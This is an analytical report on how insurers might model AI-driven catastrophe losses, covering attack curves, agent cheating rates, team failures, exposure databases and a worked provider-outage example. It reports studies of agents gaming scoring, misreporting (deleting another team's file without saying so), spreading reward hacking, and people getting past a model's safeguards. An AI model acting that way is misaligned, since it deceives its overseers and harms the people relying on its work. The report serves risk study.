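Hours to break in, compared with hours to detection, would pass the tests for an intensity measure better than an abstract capability score does. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. A company that checks its alarms once a day has a fair chance of catching the slower attack before it succeeds, but a poor chance of catching the faster one.

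Tests with several levels of difficulty should also add points to the curve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older model on Irregular's own challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This looks much more like a gradual rise. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Either the samples are small or the labels don't measure how difficult a target is for an AI. A curve needs a scale of defence whose levels at least go from easier to harder.

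The choice of target can matter more than every other factor. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested nine leading models, which all scored near the maximum against a planted flaw but zero against a real one in a large software library. A curve fitted to the planted-flaw results would have wrongly predicted success on the real one.

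An insurer's damage curve can be gradual even when the curve for each company it insures is steep. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies whose defences are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 10. Each one-point rise in attackers' capability then exposes about 100 more of them. If 800 of the companies instead share the same security software and score between 4 and 5, a single new AI model could expose all 800 at once. The insurer therefore needs to know how its customers' defences are spread more than it needs the exact curve for any one of them.

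### What a cheating rate measures

Tests of how agents behave might supply data on misbehaving agents. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates across the 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

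The gap is almost eighty-fold, far larger than most differences between building types. Rates also vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so an insurer that recorded only "Google" would learn very little about how often a client's model cheats.

Still, these percentages are closer to event rates than to measures of damage. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That team might lose an hour or a month, depending on whether it can rebuild the file. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of how severity varies. The website has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier rated 79% of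 them as harmless or easily recoverable, 17% as costly to fix, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that did nothing interesting, so these shares can't go straight into a model.

The averages also hide differences between scenarios. Gray Swan's figure is the mean of 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.8% could mean 0.8% in every scenario, or 20% in one and zero in the other 24. An insurer whose customers all use agents for that one task would want the score for that scenario as well as the mean.

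Instructions can shift the rate about as much as a change of model. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on hacking tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Like storm shutters, the stricter instructions reduced the risk overall, but they made four of the models cheat more. A modeller therefore can't simply give every customer with good instructions the same discount.

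Cheating also distorts capability tests. Before the stricter instructions, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published answers, which wouldn't help them break into a real company. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An attack curve that uses raw scores may therefore put some models too far to the right.

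### Gallagher Re's objection to benchmarks

In June 2026 Gallagher Re argued that benchmarks can't do this job. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models would fail together. A model can score highly and still make inconsistent decisions or invent facts.

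Gallagher Re also warned that developers increasingly shape their models around the tests, which inflates scores and may make the models more alike (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). If so, the benchmarks would increase accumulation, which they don't measure.

The criticism applies to most benchmarks, but it is a reason to change the tests rather than to give up on testing. Gray Swan already measures how often agents fail in one particular way. Gallagher Re itself asks for tests that use realistic inputs and hostile users, are repeated as developers update their models, and measure consistency and the potential for simultaneous failures.

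Evaluators can measure coinciding failures without much difficulty. Suppose two AI models attempt the same 1,000 tasks and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about ten tasks, so a company that uses the second model to check the first would catch about 90 of its 100 errors. If they are both wrong on 80 tasks, the company would catch only 20. An ordinary benchmark would score both models at 90% in either case. To show the difference, the evaluator only has to publish the results task by task, or at least the overlap between each pair of models.

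Lack of access to models is the harder problem to fix. Gallagher Re points out that independent evaluators often can't test models that developers release only to selected partners. The AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but insurers can't count on such access.

A damage curve for agents also requires running the same test at different levels of intensity. An evaluator could give one agent read-only access, then write access, then administrator access, and record the cost of repairing any damage each time. The evaluator could then repeat the series with backups in place, and again with human approval required, to see how far each safeguard moves the curve. This requires no unusual technology, but it would be slow and need funding.

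### When damage doesn't add up

A hurricane model can add up the damage to 1,000 houses because, at a given wind speed, the damage to one house depends little on the damage to its neighbors. Flying debris is a small exception. Interacting AI agents may affect one another much more, in which case no curve for a single agent will give the right total.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model (one manager and eight programmers). In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to balance catching at least 95% of cases against keeping costs low, and couldn't do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it left 16 or 17 more of the test's 28 sepsis patients untreated.

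Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and more likely to leave any harm they noticed to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank by 84%. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

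A modeller can't predict the size of this gap from tests of single agents. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis but the smallest, at 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. All five models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a trade-off, so the teams that missed more patients also saved more money. The gap may therefore differ in size on other work, but it will probably still follow no pattern.

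When agents work for different people and share a resource, losses per person depend on how many agents there are, which a curve for one customer leaves out. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

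Small design choices greatly affected how well teams of agents performed. In a test with shared bookings and food orders, one person's request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these cases with the check, and in 46% when they were rerun without it. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Teams therefore aren't always worse than single agents, and a fixed penalty for every team would be wrong for well-designed ones.

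Bad behaviour can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and 300 of them have a cheating neighbour. At these rates, it should expect 132 of the 300 and 14 of the other 700 to cheat, or 146 in total, compared with 20 if it applied the 2% rate to everyone.

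Here the damage curve becomes self-amplifying. If each cheating agent leads *m* others to cheat on average, and *m* is below one, a single first cheat leads to a total of:

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.5 the total is two, at 0.8 five, and at 0.9 ten. Above one, cheating spreads until there are no agents left for it to spread to. A small error in *m* therefore changes the total much more when *m* is close to one. Detecting a cheat isn't enough to stop the spread, since 34% of Vaid's agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

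Agents' losses can coincide even if the agents don't communicate. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents had nine jobs and a choice of two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. They all chose the larger service in all 24 trials, so the smaller service's two places stayed empty. If agents all responded to an outage by switching to the same spare supplier, they could overload it in the same way. A spare supplier that protects one customer might then protect very few when they all need it at once.

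### Evidence that would settle the matter

Outages offer the easiest test. After two long outages with different causes, an insurer could compare the losses of similar companies that lost service for the same number of hours. If the cause makes little difference, hours without service is a good enough measure of intensity, and the insurer can use losses from a software failure to estimate the cost of a cyber attack that takes down the same service. The comparison would need claims or loss records from a few dozen companies in each outage, which several cyber insurers could probably assemble together.

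For cyberattacks, an evaluator could run several AI models against 30 networks of different strengths, with security staff defending some of them. It could fit a curve to the results from 20 networks and test how well it predicts the other ten. A curve that predicted the number of break-ins to within a factor of two would be useful, given how much existing cyber models disagree. The curve should also predict the results of the next AI model released, which is harder. Otherwise it could be out of date before a one-year insurance policy ends.

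The obvious experiment for agents is to measure damage with one agent and with a team of five, then use the results to predict the damage with a team of 50. If the prediction fails, modellers will have to simulate whole teams, as pandemic modellers simulate whole outbreaks, and will need to know how each customer's agents are connected.

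## What would an exposure database of AI use record?

An insurer would need many facts about a company before it could apply a damage curve, including how the company's agents connect to each other. For a house, the exposure database holds an address, a building type and a rebuilding cost. Each has an equivalent for AI, but all of the equivalents are harder to look up.

In a property catastrophe model, a building's address determines which storms reach it. Outages and flaws reach a company through its suppliers, so the equivalent of an address is the company's place in a network of models, cloud hosts and software. A company can have several places in that network and can change suppliers without telling its insurer. The equivalent of a building type is what the company lets its AI do and how people check the work. Rebuilding cost is the hardest to translate, because a company's AI can harm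 customers whose losses exceed everything the company owns. The database therefore needs one value for what the company could lose and another for the harm it could do to others.

### A hospital group's record

The table shows a possible record for an invented group of six hospitals with an income of $2 billion a year. It has a column for each use of AI, because the same model can do both harmless and dangerous work in the same building.

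| | Note-taking | Appointments | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version unknown | Model B, version 4 | Model A, version 3 |
| Access route | Inside a product the group bought | Directly from the developer | Through a cloud host |
| Cloud host | Unknown | Cloud X | Cloud X |
| Task | Drafts doctors' notes | Ranks patients by urgency and books them | Sends bills to health insurers |
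| Autonomy and permissions | Writes drafts only | Books and moves appointments | Sends bills under $5,000 alone |
| Connected tools | Patient records | Patient records, calendar, text messages | Billing system, email |
| Spare supplier | None | Model A on Cloud X, tested in March | None, but staff can cope for three days |
| Human review | A doctor signs every note | A nurse checks urgent cases | Staff check one bill in 50 |
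| Income at stake per day | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $4 million, mostly delayed |
| Third parties affected | 600,000 patients a year | 600,000 patients a year | 40 health insurers |

The appointments system has a backup that works if Model B fails. But if Cloud X fails, the system, its backup and billing all stop. An insurer that recorded only the names of the models would miss this shared dependence on Cloud X.

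The income figures also have to be calculated. Doctors spend about one hour on paperwork for every five hours of care, according to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report on business use of AI from the investment firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the note-taking tool halves that paperwork. A doctor who loses the tool and works the same hours can provide about 8% less care. If doctors' appointments bring in $3.6 million a day, the group loses $300,000 a day.

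The unknown entries are realistic, because a company may never learn which model is inside an AI product it buys. Tully and colleagues found that companies buy 76% of their AI uses ready-made. They also found that, as of November 2025, only 16% of large companies' AI deployments were true agents, which plan and act on their own. That share has probably risen since, so the permissions row matters more each year.

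### Scans, forms and usage logs

Cyber insurers already scan companies' systems from the outside. Laux and colleagues explain that such a scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. For the hospital group, a scan might fill in part of the top row and leave the rest of the table empty.

They list questions that an insurer would still have to ask, such as how widely the company uses AI, which connections to other software it permits, whether an outside firm set up the system, and whether the AI supports staff or replaces them. The last answer affects the row on spare suppliers, because a hospital that has laid off its billing staff can't return to billing by hand.

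A questionnaire can cover these points, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete. One good reason is that a typical company has acquired its AI through separate purchases by different teams, as Insurance Journal's *AI Insurance Is Not Cyber Insurance With Extra Steps* (2026) points out. Some staff bypass the purchasing department altogether. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, and that the share may be close to 40% if tools employees pay for themselves are included. The risk manager who completes the form may not know about these tools.

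Answers also go out of date quickly. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) describes large companies trying to rely less on other firms' AI. A decision like that can make a company's record wrong within weeks. If 5% of a database's entries change each month, only 54% are still correct after a year, which is how long most policies last.

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses | Main obstacle |
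|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scan | Some of the suppliers | Tasks, permissions, review | Companies can hide or block the signs |
| Questionnaire | Tasks, review, income | Unofficial tools, later changes | Customers fear that frank answers will raise the price |
| Provider's usage logs | Model version, amount of use | Companies that buy through a vendor | Confidential data, and little reason to share it |
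| Audit | Permissions, tested backups | Changes after the visit | Cost, and findings that could help someone sue |
| Company database | Name, industry, income | Almost all AI use | Licence fees, and poor coverage of small firms |

Usage logs are the best way to keep the record current. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to begin with frequent, laborious tests of their customers' systems and later to get usage data from cloud and model providers. Customers may resist this sharing. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy is a real drawback in its dealings with customers. Passing data to insurers would be harder to defend. But insurers don't need the text of conversations, and daily totals for each model version would show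 that a customer had switched. Even complete logs would not identify everyone who relies on a model, because the developer of Model A can see the note-taking company's account but not the hospitals that company serves.

Audits are the best source for permissions and backups, but their quality varies. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 500 firms in Britain sell checks on AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. There is also evidence that cyber insurers have helped customers bury damaging findings to protect them from lawsuits. If the same happens with AI, the database will lack its most important entries.

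An insurer would probably have to combine these sources. It could scan every customer monthly, send questions when something changes, and save audits for the few customers that could cause the largest losses.

### From chip factories to doctors' notes

The rows for models, hosts and tools describe only the last part of a long supply chain. Laux and colleagues trace the chain from the lithography machines used to make chips, through chip factories such as TSMC's, Nvidia's processors and software, and cloud data centres, to the models themselves. After the models come platforms that give access to them, tools for building applications, and the applications that employees use, such as Microsoft Copilot.

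They consider the layers nearest the customer the most likely sources of accumulation. Timing supports this view, because a failed cloud host or model stops work within minutes, while a chip factory closure delays new data centres but leaves existing ones running.

A modeller can draw the chain as a dependency graph, with a point for each supplier and each use of AI, and an arrow from each supplier to whatever depends on it. To find an event's footprint, the modeller starts at the point that failed and follows the arrows, stopping wherever a working backup takes over.

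Filling gaps in the graph separately for each policyholder can understate the largest loss. If the insurer doesn't know which cloud hosts the note-taking product, it could use market shares, much as hurricane modellers make assumptions about a house when they know only its postcode. Suppose that 1,000 insured hospitals use the product and that Cloud X has 28% of the market. Guessing separately for each hospital puts about 280 of them on Cloud X. But if the product has only one host, there is a 28% chance that all 1,000 hospitals are on Cloud X and a 72% chance that none are. The average is the same, but the largest loss is more than three times as high.

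### Three kinds of accumulation

Trout and colleagues divide accumulation into single points of failure, shared triggers (which they call correlation) and interactions between agents. A dependency graph of suppliers handles only single points of failure well. One of their examples is a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. OpenAI reversed it a week later. To find who was exposed, an insurer would need to know which model version each customer was using and when.

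Shared triggers can affect companies that have no supplier in common. Besides court rulings, Trout and colleagues describe weaknesses in technology that almost everyone uses, such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools. So far researchers have only demonstrated attacks on such weaknesses. Because a list of suppliers wouldn't include this information, an insurer would also need to record which standards a company uses, which practices it follows and which courts have jurisdiction over it.

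Interactions are the hardest to record because the danger comes from dealings between companies. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts while answering other people, which made the character easier to bring out, even though no supplier had failed. For agents, Trout and colleagues want a map of which ones deal with each other and how much traffic passes between them, but they report that nobody systematically tracks this. Separate records for each company can't supply the map, because 1,000 companies form 499,500 possible pairs and each company sees only its own side of a conversation.

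### Where the 80% and 60% come from

Trout and colleagues attribute over 80% of AI deployments to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they also list the share of agents that rely on these providers among the things nobody systematically tracks. The two statements are hard to reconcile because the figure comes from a narrower estimate. Tully and colleagues, who work for an investor in Anthropic, estimated that the three companies had 88% of large companies' use of models through APIs, the connections that let software call a model. They surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies already using AI. Their shares approximate dollars spent, so one heavy user can outweigh thousands of small ones.

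*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey report by the rival investor a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending. The Menlo report gives it 27% and puts Anthropic first with 40%. a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. They expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. These shares total 89%, so the two surveys broadly agree on the three providers' combined share.

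Each provider's share matters more to an insurer than the combined share, since the three providers are unlikely to fail together. A failure at OpenAI would affect twice as much spending on a16z's figures as on Menlo's. Both surveys date from 2025, so neither is reliable for the end of 2026.

Trout and colleagues also say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) supports that figure for cloud computing in general, giving the three companies 63% of business spending in the third quarter of 2025. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives them shares of 28%, 21% and 14% for the fourth quarter, which also total 63%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives a more recent total of 67%, but their combined share probably hasn't risen. CRN had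 put it at 68% for the fourth quarter of 2025, five points above TechInsights' total, so it may define the market more narrowly.

None of these figures measures AI agents' computing separately. The three large hosts' share of AI work could be well below 60%, because specialist AI hosts are growing quickly, and one of them, CoreWeave, already takes in more than $1.5 billion a quarter. The share could also be above 60% if companies run their agents where they already keep their data.

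### What a working backup is worth

Trout and colleagues cite no data for their claim that most application developers have a backup provider ready to take over. Surveys of which models companies use don't show whether they have a backup. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% had adopted OpenAI's models or applications and nearly 55% had adopted Anthropic's. Those shares add up to about 140%, so roughly 40% or more of the companies must have used both. But a company that uses one provider to write code and the other to answer customers doesn't have a backup for either task.

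The missing figure greatly affects the loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, 400 of which rely on the same provider, and a long outage costs each company that can't switch $500,000. In the last column, the other providers have room for only 150 of the 400.

| Share of the 400 with a backup | Loss if every backup works | Loss if there is room for 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $200 million |
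| 50% | $100 million | $125 million |
| 80% | $40 million | $125 million |
| 90% | $20 million | $125 million |

If every backup works, an insurer that believes 90% of its customers have one when only 80% do will underestimate its largest loss by half. If there is only enough spare capacity for 150 companies to switch, backups beyond the first 150 don't reduce the loss. The database should therefore record when each company last tested its backup and whether it has reserved capacity. The modeller still has to estimate how many companies will try to switch at once.

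### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a mild real-world test of dependence on a model. Anthropic released it on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received a government letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

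Willison (2026) published a log from a program that kept sending Fable 5 a short greeting. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order. The next attempt failed with a message to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The program didn't switch automatically, so a company whose software specified Fable 5 would have needed someone to change it on a Friday night.

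Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1 and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. The restored service had a stricter filter, which blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. A record that listed only "Fable 5" would be the same for early June and July, even though the service had changed.

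Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but gave no figures for their losses. Those losses would be a poor guide to the failure of a whole provider, because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models kept working. The case does show that the database should record the model version and access route, and perhaps users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

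The reason for the order is more worrying for an insurer than the outage. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. If the government had treated that ability as grounds for withdrawing any model, it could have removed several providers' models at once. A backup with a rival company protects against a failure at one provider, but it may not help if the government withdraws both companies' models for the same reason.

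### People who use no AI

Even a perfect record of AI use would leave out many of the people AI can harm. The hospital group's patients never chose Model B, and the FortiGate attacker's victims didn't have to use AI to be attacked. The right exposure database for attacks is the one cyber modellers already have, which covers companies with networked computers.

An engineered pathogen exposes everyone, whether or not they use AI, so the model needs the same population data as a pandemic model. Suppose the pathogen kills 100,000 people in a country of 100 million, where an insurer has sold $100,000 life policies to 2 million people. If its customers die at the same rate as everyone else, the insurer pays for 2,000 deaths, or $200 million, however many of its customers used AI. The other 98,000 deaths lead to no claims on this insurer, but a government running the same model would want to count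 them.

A database of AI use is most useful for estimating losses from provider failures, shared errors and misbehaving agents. It can't put an upper limit on losses from the worst events, because an insurer that stopped covering companies that use AI could still face large claims on its life, health and cyber policies.

### A trial with 50 companies

A small trial could show whether such a database is feasible. Several insurers could complete the hospital group's table for 50 customers of different sizes, first by questionnaire and then by audit, and repeat both after six months. They would learn how many answers were wrong at the start and how many went out of date. The provider and host rows might be accurate and current enough for outage cover even if the rows on tasks and permissions were not.

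Real outages, even short ones, would provide a second test. Before one happens, the insurers could write down which of the 50 companies would lose service if each major provider failed. Afterwards, they could ask the companies what had stopped and whether their backups had worked.

A larger database would need insurers to share data, which they have often refused to do when they thought their data gave them a pricing advantage. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data loses its value too quickly to be worth hoarding, and they note that American antitrust law doesn't stop insurers from pooling claims data. They propose a shared database of incidents that would list the model, the product version and the cause. Aviation has long had a reporting system that protects the identity of those who report, and Trout and colleagues credit that system with improving safety.

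They also want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents, because companies are unlikely to report embarrassing near misses voluntarily. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents in high-risk uses, but much of that data will go only to regulators. An American plan for an AI information-sharing centre seems to have stalled, and it would have served only critical infrastructure.

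Incident reports show where AI failed, but an insurer also needs to know where it is working normally, so a reporting duty on insurers would be more useful. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Council of Lloyd's track AI exposure across its market. The Council could start by asking each syndicate for the total limits of its policies exposed to each major model provider and cloud host, with a separate total for "unknown". If "unknown" is still the largest entry after two or three years, insurers should set their outage limits as if every customer used the same provider.

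## A worked example of a model provider failing

An outage at a model provider is the easiest AI catastrophe to model with the whole template, because its intensity can be measured in hours without service and some cyber policies already cover outages. This example starts with a list of events and ends with an exceedance curve for one insurer. The insurer, its customers and the event rates are invented.

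The insurer covers 1,000 firms. Half of them depend on an AI model from provider A, and 40% of those have a working backup, so 300 firms stop when provider A does. A stopped firm loses $100,000 a day. Each policy has a $1 million limit and a 12-hour waiting period, so the insurer pays nothing for the first 12 hours of an outage.

Provider A has an 8-hour outage twice a year and a three-day outage once a decade. Once in 50 years, its models disappear from the market for 21 days. The fourth event is a flaw shared by all providers, which stops all 1,000 firms for 21 days. Backups don't help because they have the same flaw. The assumed rate of this event is 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

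### From days to dollars

If a firm stops for *d* days, the insurer pays:

min($1 million, $100,000 × max(0, *d* − 0.5))

A three-day outage therefore costs the insurer $250,000 per firm, or $75 million for 300 firms. A 21-day outage would cost it $2.05 million per firm without the limit, so it pays the $1 million limit for each firm.

| Event | Yearly rate | Firms stopped | Total loss | Insured loss |
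|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour outage | 2 | 300 | $10 million | $0 |
| 3-day outage | 0.1 | 300 | $90 million | $75 million |
| 21-day withdrawal | 0.02 | 300 | $630 million | $300 million |
| 21-day shared flaw | 0.005 | 1,000 | $2.1 billion | $1 billion |

A firm uses up its limit after ten and a half days. If the withdrawal lasted 60 days, the insurer would still pay $300 million, while the total loss would rise to $1.8 billion.

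The average annual loss is $18.5 million for the insurer and $52.1 million in total. The 8-hour outages account for $20 million of the total, more than any other event, and the insurer pays for none of it.

The average policy costs the insurer $18,500 a year, but each of the 300 exposed firms costs it an average of $50,000, and each of the other 700 costs $5,000. An insurer that can't tell which backups work would have to charge similar firms the same price, so the exposed ones would pay less than they cost the insurer on average.

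The same rates give this exceedance table.

| Insured loss of at least | Total loss of at least | Yearly rate | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | $90 million | 0.125 | 8 years |
| $300 million | $630 million | 0.025 | 40 years |
| $1 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.005 | 200 years |

The 1-in-200 insured loss is therefore the $1 billion loss from the shared flaw. Capital rules often use this return period, so the rarest event in the catalogue determines how much money the insurer has to hold.

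### Changing one assumption at a time

| Version | Average annual loss, insured | Average annual loss, total | 1-in-50 insured loss | 1-in-200 insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $18.5 million | $52.1 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Only 10% have a working backup | $25.3 million | $72.9 million | $450 million | $1 billion |
| Shared flaw five times as likely | $38.5 million | $94.1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
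| Shared flaw once in 250 years | $17.5 million | $50 million | $300 million | $300 million |

If the backup share falls to 10%, provider A's failures stop 450 firms instead of 300, and the insurer's average loss rises by 36%. The 1-in-200 loss doesn't change, because the shared flaw already stops every firm.

Making the flaw five times as likely more than doubles the insurer's average loss. The 1-in-200 loss stays the same because every policy has already reached its limit, but the insurer should now expect to lose $1 billion once in 40 years.

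In the last row, reducing the flaw's assumed frequency from once in 200 years to once in 250 cuts the average loss by only 5% but the 1-in-200 loss by 70%. Even the original result depends on rounding, because a rate of 0.005 gives an annual probability slightly below 1 in 200.

By counting 8-hour outages, the insurer can get a decent estimate of their rate within two years, but these outages cost it nothing. A flaw that stopped every AI provider for three weeks could bankrupt it, and that has never happened. A few years without such an event fit a rate of once in 40 years about as well as once in 250, so nobody could defend one rate over the other.

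The loss curve jumps from $300 million to $1 billion partly because the example has only four events. The 2019 cyber study by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube used 23 scenarios, and its curve was much smoother. Insurance Journal reports the study's 1-in-200 loss as just over $16 billion, only about a tenth above its 1-in-100 loss. A modeller could smooth the example's curve by adding milder flaws that stop 400 or 700 firms, but each would need its own rate, and there is no more evidence for those rates than for the original four.

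### Where the $5 billion to $15 billion came from

Rosanes estimates the loss from the November 2025 technology outage at $5 billion to $15 billion. Even the low end is more than twice the worst total loss in the example. The comparison would be useful if we knew how the estimate was calculated.

Rosanes attributes the figure to "industry assessments" and adds that the reinsurer Munich Re cited the event. Bolivar, in *Fraud overtakes ransomware in cyber risk rankings for insurers*, uses almost the same sentence in a story about Munich Re's annual cyber report. But the text of that report, *Cyber insurance* (2026), mentions neither the figure nor the outage.

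The range more likely came from the broker WTW, which published it in February 2026 in *Cyber risk* (Barberi, 2026). *Cyber risk* identifies the provider as Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites. Several other numbers in Bolivar's story match Barberi's, including a 45% rise in ransomware attacks and a 50% fall in average payments. Barberi gives no source for the outage figure.

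Merginit's *Incident Report*, an unsigned blog post apparently written the day after the outage, gives the same range, $5 billion to $15 billion, but *per hour* and without a source. That rate can't be right, because the whole world economy produces only about $13 billion an hour and Cloudflare handles roughly 20% of web traffic. Perhaps someone dropped the words "per hour", or WTW and the blog both copied an earlier mistake.

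Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage* puts the loss for the same event at just over $250 million, a twentieth of the low end of the other range. This estimate is also rough, but it is broken down by source. Up to about $170 million comes from merchants who sell through Shopify, and most of the rest comes from services such as X, Spotify and ChatGPT. A modeller should use Forrester's figure rather than the other range.

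The outage also belongs at the mild end of the event list. It began at 11:20 UTC, according to Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Merginit's timeline shows traffic flowing again by 14:30 and the incident closed by 17:06, so a policy with a 12-hour waiting period would have paid nothing. ITPro's *The Cloudflare outage explained* lists ChatGPT among the affected services, but the cause was a supplier's failure, not an AI model's.

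### A closer match from November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for almost 24 hours from November 12, 2026. Many firms share the service, and although it isn't an AI model, there are much better data on who was exposed. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Cyberwrite scanned 50,000 companies and found that 50.1% used it. That is almost exactly the invented share for provider A, although the real share ranged from 31% in Spain to 71% in Australia.

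Cyberwrite then calculated that if all of those companies lost their entire income for 24 hours, the total loss would be $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion, or about $300,000 per company. Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were 4% of the group but accounted for more than 70% of the loss. The rest would lose an average of roughly $90,000 each, close to the example's $100,000.

A weakness of the example is that it gives every firm the same daily loss. If large firms made up 4% of the stopped firms and bore 72% of the same total loss, they would lose $1.8 million a day each and the others about $29,000. The large firms would reach their limits within a day or so, so the insurer would lose less.

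| Event | Insured loss, equal firms | Insured loss, 4% of firms bear 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-day outage | $75 million | $33 million |
| 21-day withdrawal | $300 million | $184 million |
| 21-day shared flaw | $1 billion | $614 million |

The average annual insured loss drops from $18.5 million to about $10 million. Large companies usually buy higher limits, which would raise the loss again. An insurer therefore needs the actual limit and income of each large customer, but could probably use averages for the small ones.

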